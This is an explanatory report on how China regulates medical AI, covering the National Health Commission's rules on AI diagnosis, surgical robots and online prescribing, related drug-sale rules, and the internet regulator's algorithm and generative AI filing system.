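# How the medical AI rules of China's National Health Commission fit China's wider AI governance

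## Who regulates medical AI in China, and how did the arrangement come about?

Medical AI is software that does part of the work of health care, such as marking a suspicious spot on a scan, proposing a diagnosis to a doctor, or answering a patient's questions about a symptom. China has no general law on artificial intelligence, and no single agency is responsible for its medical uses. Instead, several central bodies set rules for hospitals and developers. Most of these bodies already regulated some part of medicine or the internet and have since extended their remits to cover AI.

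The State Council, China's cabinet, sets national plans and leaves ministries to carry them out. The National Health Commission (NHC), the health ministry, regulates hospitals, doctors and medical practice. The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), the counterpart of the US Food and Drug Administration, regulates medical products. Companies need its approval, called device registration, before selling software that counts as a medical device. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services, and its rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI apply in every industry. The National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public medical insurance, sets the terms on which public hospitals may charge for AI-assisted services.

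The agencies divide responsibility by activity, so one product can fall under several of them. A program that looks for lung nodules on CT scans is a medical device, so its maker deals with the NMPA, while the hospital that buys it must follow the NHC's rules on diagnosis when using it. A language model that a hospital runs internally to draft notes for its own doctors falls mostly under the NHC. A health chatbot that anyone can download is an online service, so it falls under the CAC. If the operator connects that chatbot to doctors who treat patients online, the NHC's rules apply as well, and if the operator claims it can diagnose disease, the NMPA may regard it as a device.

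### What force each kind of document has

Chinese agencies issue documents with very different legal force, often under similar-sounding titles. The Legislation Law and the Administrative Penalty Law determine most of how these documents rank.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone; may create any kind of penalty |
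| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binds everyone, but ranks below laws; may create penalties short of detention |
| Ministerial regulation | A ministry or an agency such as the CAC | Binds everyone in that agency's field; on its own authority may create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines |
| Normative document | Any government body | Directs lower offices and the institutions they supervise; may not create penalties |
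| Standard | Standards authorities, often with a ministry | Mandatory national standards bind; recommended ones are voluntary unless a rule or contract requires them |

The documents that deal with medical AI by name rank rather low in this table. The NHC's main texts, its 2022 online care rules and its 2025 Opinions on "AI + healthcare", are normative documents. The CAC's rules on algorithms and generative AI are ministerial regulations, which rank one step higher. Device registration has the strongest legal basis of the three because it rests on an administrative regulation of the State Council.

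The low legal rank of an NHC notice matters most in court. A judge hearing a case against an agency must apply laws and administrative regulations, takes ministerial regulations as a reference, and can decline to rely on a normative document that is unlawful. Rank matters less in hospitals, because health authorities license, inspect and grade them, which gives a hospital director good reason to follow an NHC notice even if it carries no fine. Inspectors can also punish conduct that breaches the notice if it violates a law that carries penalties, such as the one on physicians.

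### The 2017 Plan

The State Council released its first comprehensive policy on AI, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, on 20 July 2017. China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, lists the plan as government policy that is still valid and applies nationwide. The plan guides ministries and provinces, and companies cannot be fined for failing to meet it.

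The text, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), sets targets for three dates. By 2020, Chinese AI was to be on a par with that of the most advanced countries, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, China was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and use AI widely in medicine, manufacturing, farming and other fields, with a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion.

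The State Council set a timetable for rules alongside the industrial one. It wanted the first ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas" by 2020. By 2025 it expected an initial body of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, together with the ability to assess and control the security of AI systems. By 2030 that body of law was to be more comprehensive. The timetable put rules for particular areas before a general system, and regulation has roughly followed that order.

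The plan's section on public services includes a paragraph on medicine, which is almost entirely a list of things to build: surgical robots that work with a human surgeon, assistants for clinics, wearable monitors, image recognition, pathology classification, consultation across several specialties, drug development and epidemic surveillance. The paragraph mentions regulation only once, in a call for "intelligent pharmaceutical regulation", which reads more like encouragement for regulators to use AI than a demand for rules about it.

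Medicine was not an early priority for legislation either. In the chapter on law, according to DigiChina's translation, the State Council asked for faster work on safety rules for autonomous driving and service robots because these uses were already comparatively well established. For medical care, it promised only to study how existing policy should adapt. In the same chapter, it called for research into civil and criminal liability and for a system to make AI traceable and hold someone accountable for it. Elsewhere, it proposed supervising AI at two levels, design and application. This somewhat resembles the present split between the NMPA, which examines the product, and the NHC, which governs its use, although the proposal does not assign either level to an agency.

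### "AI Plus" and the ministries' own versions

The State Council renewed the programme in August 2025 with its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, usually called "AI Plus". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025). The opinions do not name the 2017 Plan, but analysts have treated them as its successor, and the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* places them in the same strategic roadmap.

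By then the emphasis had shifted from inventing AI to using it. The 2017 Plan had measured success largely by the size of the industry, but the State Council now set targets for adoption. Smart devices and AI agents were to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The document's only sentence on health care, in the part on people's livelihoods, calls for exploring high-quality health assistants that everyone can use and for the "orderly" spread of AI into assisted diagnosis, health management and health insurance services. The passages on safety cover opaque models, hallucinations (fluent but false output) and algorithmic bias. They call for better laws, ethics codes, security assessments and filing systems, but include no safeguards specific to medicine.

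The ministries were left to fill that gap. Under the opinions, as CSET translates them, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, coordinates the initiative, and every department and region adapts it to its own conditions. Documents for individual sectors followed. The NDRC and the energy regulator wrote one for energy, which CSET translates as *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission*. CSET has also translated the documents for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, and for schools and universities, *"AI + Education" Action Plan*.

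The NHC's 2025 Opinions are one of these documents. They come from the NHC and four other bodies and are dated 20 October 2025, two months after the State Council acted. Chinese ministries usually use "implementation opinions" to put a higher document into effect, so the NHC's much longer text draws its authority from the State Council's one sentence on health. More such documents are likely. NDRC officials said in November 2026 that the initiative would deepen throughout the 2026–30 five-year plan, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

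### Two meanings of "vertical"

Writers on AI policy often call China's approach "vertical". A standard source is the Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023), by Matt O'Shaughnessy and Matt Sheehan, which compares China with the European Union. It defines a vertical approach as separate regulations for different applications or types of AI, and a horizontal approach as one comprehensive regulation for the many effects of AI. It places China's algorithm rules towards the vertical end and the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, towards the horizontal end.

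The Chinese examples were the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. The recommendation rules require companies to avoid price discrimination and forbid them to let an algorithm overwork delivery drivers. The deep synthesis rules require providers to get a person's consent before altering that person's face or voice. Neither set of duties would make sense for the other technology, which is the best argument for writing separate rules for each.

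O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan's comparison is more careful than the slogan people have taken from it, since they said neither side's approach is purely horizontal or purely vertical. They considered China's algorithm registry, to which companies report how their algorithms work, a horizontal tool because regulators can use it under several different regulations. They also thought the separate rules might become building blocks for a general regime, as had happened in Chinese internet regulation before the Cybersecurity Law. Until then, they warned, China risked having a patchwork of rules that was poorly thought out as a whole and expensive to comply with.

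In medicine, "vertical" regulation can mean either one rule per technology or one rule-maker per industry, as when a health ministry looks after medicine and an energy regulator looks after power stations. Both senses occur in the Carnegie Endowment comparison. Its definition concerns applications and types of AI, but in a later passage on the United States, "vertical sectoral regulators" means government departments that each oversee one industry.

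China has both technology rules and sector rules for AI, and they overlap. Each of the CAC's rules covers a particular technology across many industries, so its regulation on recommendation algorithms applies to a shopping app and a health app alike. The NHC's rules apply only to health care but cover many technologies, so a hospital has to consider them whether it uses an image classifier or a language model. The operator of a medical chatbot therefore has to comply with both sets of rules. Readers who take China's "vertical" regulation of AI to mean regulation industry by industry may wrongly conclude that the operator has to satisfy only the health ministry.

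### Where the general AI law stands

A general AI law would sit above these rules and apply across sectors. The State Council announced in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, that it would work towards one, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) recounts. In October 2025, Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) described the single comprehensive law as stalled and reported a strategic shift towards a more flexible framework.

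Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law is the nearest thing China has to a general provision on AI in a national law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the amendment on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reports that some committee members, local governments and members of the public had asked for a response to the rapid spread of AI. Under the new article, the state will support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and will encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight* highlights that the amendment also provides for stronger ethical oversight and risk monitoring.

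Article 20 sets out commitments by the state but gives hospitals and developers no specific duties and patients no specific rights. The amendment's higher fines matter more in practice, though they punish network security failures and are not specific to AI. The maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure rises from 1 million to 10 million yuan in especially grave cases. For other network operators, which can include an ordinary hospital with its own network, it rises from 100,000 to 2 million yuan where the consequences are grave. The Library of Congress gives a large-scale data leak as an example. A hospital that feeds patient records into a badly secured AI system could face such a fine, whatever the system was for.

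During 2026 officials began to speak more urgently of a general AI law. However, the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 34 numbered bills for continued or first review, and none is on AI. The "healthy development" of AI appears only among the preparatory projects, which the bodies concerned are to research and draft, with review to follow as circumstances allow. The plan's titles include a healthcare security law and a pharmacists law, but nothing on medical AI.

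In May the State Council's agenda for the year called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported. In July the NDRC promised to speed up the AI Law, according to *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) on the technology site IT之家. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, again promised faster progress on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation on 3 November. It gave no date for a draft and noted that China still had no unified national AI law. Three days later the Standing Committee ended a session in which it ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. The new laws named in People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) cover corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, not AI.

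The sector rules will probably stay in force even if China passes the general law soon. Caixin reported that Wang described two tracks: a comprehensive law, and further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Road transport is already on the second track. In 2017 the State Council singled out self-driving cars for early safety rules, and the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that went to legislators in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The State Council did not give medicine the same priority in 2017, and medical AI rules still come mainly from the ministries.

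## What do the National Health Commission's own rules require?

The NHC's rules on AI deal mainly with who may use the software and who is responsible for the result. In 2017 the ministry first set conditions for hospitals that wanted to use AI. In 2022 it banned software from replacing doctors who treat patients online. Since 2024 it has mostly urged hospitals and clinics to use more AI.

### AI as a restricted technology

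The NHC's predecessor, the National Health and Family Planning Commission, was regulating AI in hospitals months before the State Council published the 2017 Plan. The commission's gazette for early 2017 lists management norms for 15 "restricted" technologies, including stem cell transplants and two that concerned AI. Hospitals could use a restricted technology only if they met the conditions in its norm.

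The norm on AI-assisted diagnosis covers diagnostic software and decision-support systems that have proved effective in clinical trials and that strongly influence clinical decisions, such as which treatment a patient gets or whether to perform an invasive procedure. It excludes AI built into diagnostic and treatment equipment. A stand-alone program that finds lung nodules fits the definition well, because its results help doctors decide who has a biopsy. Hospitals needed suitable computers and imaging equipment, trained staff, and doctors with at least five years' experience in the departments concerned. Each doctor using the software needed a licence in the relevant specialty, five years of practice in it, and training at a base chosen by the provincial health authority.

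The commission also set out how hospitals should measure the results. In the quality indicators for AI-assisted diagnosis, a diagnosis counts as accurate if it agrees with the pathology result. The accuracy rate is the share of such cases among all those in which the hospital used the software. Another indicator compares AI-assisted diagnosis with human diagnosis, for the same time and number of staff:

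accuracy gain = (accuracy with AI − accuracy without AI) ÷ the higher of the two

If doctors were right in 80% of cases without AI and 90% with it, the gain would be 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%. Neither indicator has a pass mark, so a hospital could track its software without ever getting a result that required it to stop using the software.

Despite its title, the norm on AI-assisted treatment applies only to surgical robots, so it does not cover a language model that recommends a drug. Its conditions were much stricter than those for diagnosis. They required a department with at least ten years of clinical work, 50 beds and 1,000 operations a year, a leading position in its province, and an operating room of at least 50 square metres. The matching indicators include major complications, operations that surgeons had to finish by another method, and equipment failures during surgery.

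These norms were normative documents, but in 2018 the NHC issued a binding regulation, the Measures for the Administration of the Clinical Application of Medical Technologies (Order No. 1). The Measures sort technologies into those that hospitals may not use, those under special control, and the rest, which each hospital manages itself. The hospital bears the main responsibility in every case, and its head is the first person to answer for it. Article 4 forbids the clinical use of any technology whose safety or effectiveness is uncertain. This closes a gap in the 2017 norm, whose definition, read literally, left out software that nobody had tested in a trial.

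When the NHC revised the restricted list in 2022, it kept AI-assisted treatment and dropped AI-assisted diagnosis. Hospitals that use surgical robots therefore still have special filing and reporting duties. Under the 2018 Measures, a hospital using a diagnostic program for lung nodules now judges for itself whether its staff and equipment are adequate.

### What the 2022 online care rules forbid

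In 2022, the NHC both relaxed its control of diagnostic software and issued its plainest prohibitions on AI. The prohibitions are in the online care rules, which the NHC's general office and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued on 8 February, with immediate effect. Three of the rules' 41 articles mention AI.

Under the trial measures on online diagnosis and treatment, only a licensed medical institution may treat patients online, using its own registered doctors. Its online care is limited to follow-up visits for some common and chronic diseases, and family-doctor services. If a visit turns out to be a first consultation, Article 18 of the 2022 rules requires the doctor to end it and send the patient to a physical hospital. A company that runs a health chatbot without a licensed institution behind it therefore may not diagnose or treat anyone online, however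 good the chatbot's answers are. Such a company most needs to know where health information ends and diagnosis begins, but the 2022 rules do not define this.

Article 13 requires doctors to verify their identity before they see patients online. Neither other people nor AI software may impersonate the doctor or provide care in the doctor's place. An earlier draft required only that the doctor personally receive the patient. The final version refers to providing "diagnosis and treatment services". Gu Yang, Li Hanmeng and You Pengfei's *解读《互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）》* (2022), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, interprets the change as covering every step of online care, including diagnosis and prescribing.

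Article 21 requires the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally, and strictly forbids the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Nobody may supply the medicine before the prescription exists. Gu, Li and You think these requirements added nothing to the existing prescription rules. The NHC was responding to platforms that had let software write prescriptions or had sold drugs before filling in the paperwork. Article 21 covers only online care, but they argue that the same limit applies inside a physical hospital, where software may inform a doctor's decision but may not prescribe.

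The difficult case is a prescription that a model drafts and a doctor approves. If the doctor reads, corrects and signs it, the doctor has arguably issued it. The NHC can hardly have meant to ban every machine suggestion, because it later recommended software that proposes drugs to doctors. But if the doctor approves hundreds of drafts an hour without reading them, the software is effectively prescribing. The text contains no test for telling these cases apart, but it requires evidence that would help. Under Article 19, hospitals must keep online medical records for at least 15 years, and messages, audio and video from consultations for at least three. Under Article 25, they must make the whole process traceable and give the provincial supervision platform access to data. The same article encourages provinces to use AI to spot unreasonable care.

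### How a breach leads to a penalty

The 2022 rules contain no fines of their own. Under Article 34, an online hospital with its own licence bears its own liability, while a physical hospital is liable for an online hospital that is only a second name for it. Partners, such as the company that supplies the platform, are liable under the law and their contract. Article 35 refers inspectors to other legislation, including the Physicians Law, the Law on Traditional Chinese Medicine and the Regulations on the Administration of Medical Institutions. For accidents and disputes, Article 36 refers to the separate regulations on those subjects.

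Under the penalty procedures that the National Health Commission (2025) brought into force in June 2025, health authorities impose penalties for breaches of laws, regulations and ministerial rules. An inspector who finds software treating patients in a doctor's name therefore cannot base a penalty on Article 13 alone, and must first identify a breach of a law, regulation or ministerial rule.

The authorities can act even when no binding rule covers the conduct. Under the national plan for hospital inspections, in the version issued in Fujian province as *2026年国家医疗随机监督抽查计划* (2026), if conduct breaches policy but there is no basis for a penalty, inspectors issue a written supervisory opinion and report the institution to the health authority. The health authority orders the institution to correct the problem by a deadline and, in serious cases, holds those responsible to account.

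The inspectors' checklist does not mention AI, but it covers several things that would expose its misuse, such as restricted technologies, online care, leaks of patient data and false use of doctors' signatures. Under the plan, inspectors will sample 12% of hospitals but only 1% of village clinics, where the NHC is keen to spread AI tools.

### From restriction to promotion

In November 2024 the NHC published a reference guide with 84 scenarios for using AI in health care, each with a short concept and a longer description. They range from reading scans to managing hospital car parks and growing medicinal herbs. The guide offers hospitals ideas but does not require them to do anything.

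Most of the clinical scenarios leave the decision with a professional. In scenario 4, a tool suggests diagnoses, tests and drugs to general practitioners. The tool in scenario 16 helps pharmacists check prescriptions before the patient pays, and the one in scenario 17 warns of risky drug choices. Scenario 15 covers language models that draft medical records, such as a note-writing system that a hospital might run for its own doctors.

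A few scenarios go further. In scenario 14, patients who have left hospital can consult an expert online, or the expert's "digital double". Scenario 64 describes an acupuncture and massage robot that can assess and diagnose on its own. The digital double might escape Article 13 if its conversations count as advice rather than treatment, but the guide does not address this. A hospital that took these descriptions as permission would run a legal risk, because a reference guide cannot override the rules on who may practise medicine.

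The 2025 Opinions, the health sector's version of "AI Plus", turned this catalogue into a programme. The text printed in the National Health Commission's gazette lists 24 applications in eight areas: primary care, clinical care, patient services, traditional Chinese medicine, public health, research and teaching, management of the health system, and industry. It overwhelmingly uses verbs of promotion. Officials are to "promote" image analysis, "encourage" hospitals to move from software for one disease to software for several diseases of the same organ, and "support" provincial referral systems.

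The targets are also about adoption. By 2027, the health sector should be widely using AI services for patients and decision-support tools for primary care and specialists. It should also have high-quality datasets and a number of specialised models and agents. By 2030, AI support for diagnosis and treatment should reach nearly all primary care, and hospitals of the second grade and above should generally use AI for medical images and clinical decisions. China grades hospitals in three tiers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025), so the hospital target covers the upper two.

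Three short paragraphs in part four cover supervision. The first calls for graded management, with assessment standards that depend on whom a product serves, what it is for and how risky it is. It also mentions the filing of large medical models. The second calls for monitoring AI from development to use, and for testing large-model applications for medical quality, privacy and data security. The third calls for a system to govern authorised use of clinical data, and for "negative lists" on data security and personal information.

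The Opinions leave all of this for officials to do later. They do not specify which products are high-risk or what score a model needs to pass, and they set no penalties. They are addressed mainly to provincial authorities and the NHC's own departments and affiliated bodies, so they will affect hospitals mostly through what those offices later require. They do not mention the ban on AI prescriptions, which remains in force under the 2022 rules.

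The NHC's co-signatories were the NDRC, the industry ministry, and the national agencies for disease control and for traditional Chinese medicine. The CAC and the NMPA did not sign, although part four touches on model filing, which the CAC runs, and premarket product review, which the NMPA handles for medical devices. The signatories can call for better procedures in both areas, but they cannot change the CAC's or the NMPA's rules.

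### How the ban on AI prescriptions spread

Article 21 applies to hospitals and doctors, but an online prescription often starts at a pharmacy, where the customer chooses a drug and the platform then arranges a matching prescription. In 2026 the drug regulators began to address the problem from the pharmacy's side.

On 25 May 2026 the NMPA published a compliance guide for selling prescription drugs online. Legal Daily's *推动医药电商平台提升治理能力* (2026) reports that under the guide only licensed pharmacists may review prescriptions, AI may not do it for them, and the daily number of reviews must stay within reasonable limits. The NHC had already reserved prescribing for a human professional, and the NMPA guide now does the same for the pharmacist's check of the doctor's prescription before the sale.

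Wu Yiwen, a legal scholar at Wuhan University, told the newspaper that AI could already be quite accurate but might still produce a plausible review with a fatal mistake. Wu thought platforms that rushed huge numbers of prescriptions through AI were already breaking the measures on online drug sales. The lawyer Jiang Yang warned that a pharmacist who gives only a cursory check after an AI screening is still letting the software do the review. Jiang said possible sanctions range from fines and confiscated income to the loss of a company's drug licence. If authorities took the same view of doctors, a signature on an unread AI draft would not satisfy Article 21 either.

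The NHC prohibits AI from making the final check, but it encourages pharmacists to use AI as an aid. A program that flags dangerous drug interactions may catch one that a tired pharmacist misses.

Two provinces have since written the ban on AI prescribing into general rules for drug retail. *向“虚假问诊”“AI代开方”亮剑 江西开出治理处方药零售乱象第一方* (Shu, 2026) describes a joint notice from Jiangxi's drug, health and insurance authorities. Under the notice, a customer without a prescription may get one through an online hospital that works with the pharmacy, but a doctor must treat the customer personally and pharmacists must review the prescription. The notice forbids AI-generated prescriptions and prescriptions added after the sale. It also bars pharmacies from working with online hospitals that allow AI prescribing or sham consultations.

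The Jiangxi notice also divides enforcement more clearly than the national rules do. Market regulators punish pharmacies that sell without a valid or reviewed prescription. Health authorities punish hospitals and doctors that prescribe without seeing the patient. Insurance officials join the market regulators in cases of insurance fraud. For AI prescribing and sham consultations, all three share data and impose joint sanctions.

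Hainan's drug regulator followed in July with similar measures, partly to carry out the NMPA's guide. According to Hainan Daily's *海南全面规范处方药零售管理* (2026), the measures ban automatic AI prescribing and require both a doctor's prescription and a pharmacist's review. Authorities can refer cases for criminal prosecution and put repeat offenders on a public list of untrustworthy businesses. More authorities can now enforce the ban, and it applies more widely, but none of these three reports mentions a case of an authority punishing someone for AI prescribing.

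### Wide use, thin rules on validation

In September 2026, a National Health Commission official told a conference in Hangzhou that primary care institutions had put 19 kinds of AI application into use by August (CCTV News, *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用*, 2026). Decision support for general practitioners covered 900 counties and districts in 28 provinces, plus 21 districts in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing. AI tools for managing patients covered 578 counties and districts in 16 provinces, plus 14 districts in the same four cities.

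China has roughly 2,800 county-level areas, so decision support had reached about a third of them, with four years left to meet the 2030 target. The figures do not show how many clinics in each area use the software, how often doctors follow its advice, or whether patients do better as a result.

The main criticism of the NHC's approach concerns that last question. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, reviewed Chinese policy documents and research on AI in emergency departments and intensive care units. They found that the documents were not fully explicit about how hospitals should validate high-risk bedside tools on new patients before relying on them, and gave little detail on what to do when a model's performance drifts or its maker updates it. For daily practice, they found guidance lacking on alert fatigue (staff ignoring alarms because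 too many are false), how doctors override the software, how to adjust it to local patients, and how to record that a human checked its advice.

Part of the answer is that Gao and colleagues searched only the NHC's websites, and only for documents published from January 2021 onwards. Their search therefore excluded the 2017 norms, which include accuracy indicators, and the 2018 Measures, which forbid the clinical use of technologies whose safety or effectiveness is uncertain. It also excluded the NMPA's device registration, for which the maker of a sepsis alarm may have to produce evidence that no NHC document requires.

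These rules answer only part of the objection. Article 4 of the 2018 Measures requires certainty about safety and effectiveness without specifying how a hospital should establish it. Registration does not show that a product will work in every hospital, since a sepsis alarm that worked well in the trial hospitals may perform worse on another hospital's patients, or ring so often that nurses stop listening. The 2025 Opinions state that testing and continued monitoring are needed, but leave the methods to future standards. Until regulators write those standards, a hospital that installs such an alarm has to decide how to test it on its own wards, and the hospital's director is responsible if the test was not good enough.

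## When do the internet regulator's rules and filing system apply to medical AI?

The CAC's rules apply mainly to AI offered to the public as an online service, and rarely to software that only doctors use. A chatbot that explains cold symptoms to the public may therefore need a government filing, while a model that helps intensive-care doctors choose a drug may not, even though its mistakes could do far more harm.

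### Three sets of rules

The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) took effect on 1 March 2022 and apply to anyone who uses algorithms to provide information online. They cover algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter searches or make dispatching decisions, so they apply to a health app that ranks doctors or suggests articles about diabetes. The app's operator must explain in general terms how the algorithm works and let users switch off personalisation. Article 19 requires operators to consider what older people need when they seek medical treatment, which is the only mention of medical care in the three sets of rules.

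The deep synthesis provisions followed on 10 January 2023. Their definition of deep synthesis includes question-and-answer dialogue, so they cover a health chatbot even if it produces only text (*Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022, translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Providers must verify users' identities, review user inputs and model outputs, and conspicuously label output that might mislead the public. Tools that generate faces or voices also need a security assessment. The "digital double" of a medical expert in the NHC's 2024 guide would probably need both the label and the assessment.

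The interim measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, have consent or another legal basis for any personal information in it, and keep users' inputs confidential. Article 4, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), also requires effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. This may be the most important duty for a health chatbot, but the article doesn't set a required level of accuracy or a method for measuring it.

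A single chatbot can fall under all three sets of rules, because each defines its technology broadly enough to include text generation. It must also comply with the *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other bodies issued in March 2025. These require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The newest measures, according to the law firm overview *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) by Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi, cover AI that imitates human interaction. Developers of health companions with their own personality will have to consider those too.

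### Who files, and what they submit

In all three sets of rules, the duty to file applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". Under a 2018 regulation on security assessments, these include forums, chat groups, live streaming and other services that let the public express opinions or that can mobilise people to act. A chatbot that privately answers a question about a rash does not fit this description well, but in practice the authorities seem to read it broadly for generative AI. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the interim measures as requiring government approval of all Chinese language models before release. A company that skipped filing because its chatbot talks only about health would be taking a considerable risk.

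Three procedures have grown out of this duty, and companies can easily confuse them.

Algorithm filing is the oldest of these requirements. Within 10 working days of starting a service, the provider must file through an online system, giving its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. The national or provincial CAC office then has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and explain why. The provider must display the number on its site or app with a link to the published entry. It must report any change within 10 working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. Under the text that Toner and colleagues translated, a provider that fails to file faces a warning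 and an order to correct this. If it refuses to comply, or if the circumstances are serious, the authorities suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

Generative AI filing is more demanding. Article 17 of the interim measures mentions only a security assessment and an algorithm filing, but the CAC has added a separate procedure for generative services. The company applies through its local CAC office, and the national CAC completes the filing. Provincial guidance typically asks for the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A company can file an algorithm shortly after launch, but Pan and Xu report that it must finish the generative AI procedure before launch. The measures set no time limit for the review. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had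 cut the average review time to two months and that 216 models in the city had completed filing, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Generative AI registration is a lighter process than filing and is handled locally. It covers an application or function that directly calls a model already on file, for example through an API, which lets one program use another. A start-up whose medical question page uses someone else's filed model can probably register. If it retrains that model on thousands of consultations, it is arguably no longer calling the filed model directly and would need its own filing.

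Registration has recently become the more common route, with 224 new registrations and 133 new filings in September and October 2026. At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and 435 applications had completed registration, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 30 June 2026, the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest totals, for 31 October, are 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

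These totals cover every industry. For the new filings, the Cyberspace Administration of China gives separate figures for services that run on phones and services that imitate human interaction, but not for medical services. It requires live applications to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, prominently or on the product's details page. A patient can use the number to check which model a health chatbot uses, but not whether the chatbot gives good medical advice.

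### What the review tests

The review chiefly covers content and security. The interim measures prohibit, among other things, material that incites subversion, separatism or ethnic hatred, and require providers to prevent discrimination. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised CAC teams that audited models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions.

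An experiment by Pan and Xu suggests how seriously developers take this. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while no foreign model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so technical weakness alone is less likely to explain it. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals, ChatGLM, was a version released before the interim measures took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its result. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the gap.

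Medical accuracy is a small part of the security assessment. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published a technical document setting out what the assessment should cover. Two of its 31 risks are that answers will be seriously wrong or too unreliable to help in uses with high safety needs, such as medical information. A company's bank of at least 2,000 test questions must include at least 20 on each of these two risks, compared with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

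Twenty questions cannot show how often a chatbot misses a heart attack or whether it does worse with children than with adults, though they might expose one that recommends bleach for a sore throat. Measuring its accuracy would require testing it on a large set of realistic cases with known diagnoses, and preferably on patients as well. Gao and colleagues' complaint about weak guidance on validating bedside AI covers the CAC's rules as well as the NHC's. The complaint describes the CAC's rules fairly, but the CAC designed them for online information and has no particular expertise in intensive care.

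### Models that stay inside the hospital

Article 2 of the interim measures exempts industry associations, enterprises, educational and research institutions, public cultural bodies and "related professional bodies, etc." that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The list does not name hospitals, but it is open-ended, and a hospital can plausibly count as a professional body. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the article as excluding research and internal applications from the measures. On that reading, a hospital can run a language model for its own doctors without a generative AI filing.

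The boundary depends on who uses the service. Patients surely count as "the public", even if they can reach a chatbot only through the hospital's own app, but doctors and nurses at work do not in any ordinary sense. A discharge letter that a model drafts and a doctor corrects is a harder case, because the patient receives the text without using the model. The hospital has a good argument that it is providing medical care rather than a generative AI service. A regulator could still read the article differently, especially if the hospital sends such text to patients automatically.

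The exemption also covers only the interim measures, so a hospital still has to comply with the laws on personal information and data security, and with the NHC's rules. A filing does not replace other permits. Under Article 23, a provider must still obtain any permit that a law or administrative regulation requires, which would include device registration where the software is a medical device.

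The NHC could fill the gap with medical rules under Article 16, which tells the state's competent departments to improve their supervision of generative AI in their own fields and to write rules or guidelines by type and grade. "Competent departments" for "relevant industries and fields" clearly includes the NHC when the field is medicine, although the NHC was not among the seven bodies that issued the measures and the article does not name health among its examples of responsible departments. The NHC could, for example, require clinical testing for a model that suggests treatments but only basic checks for one that answers questions about parking.

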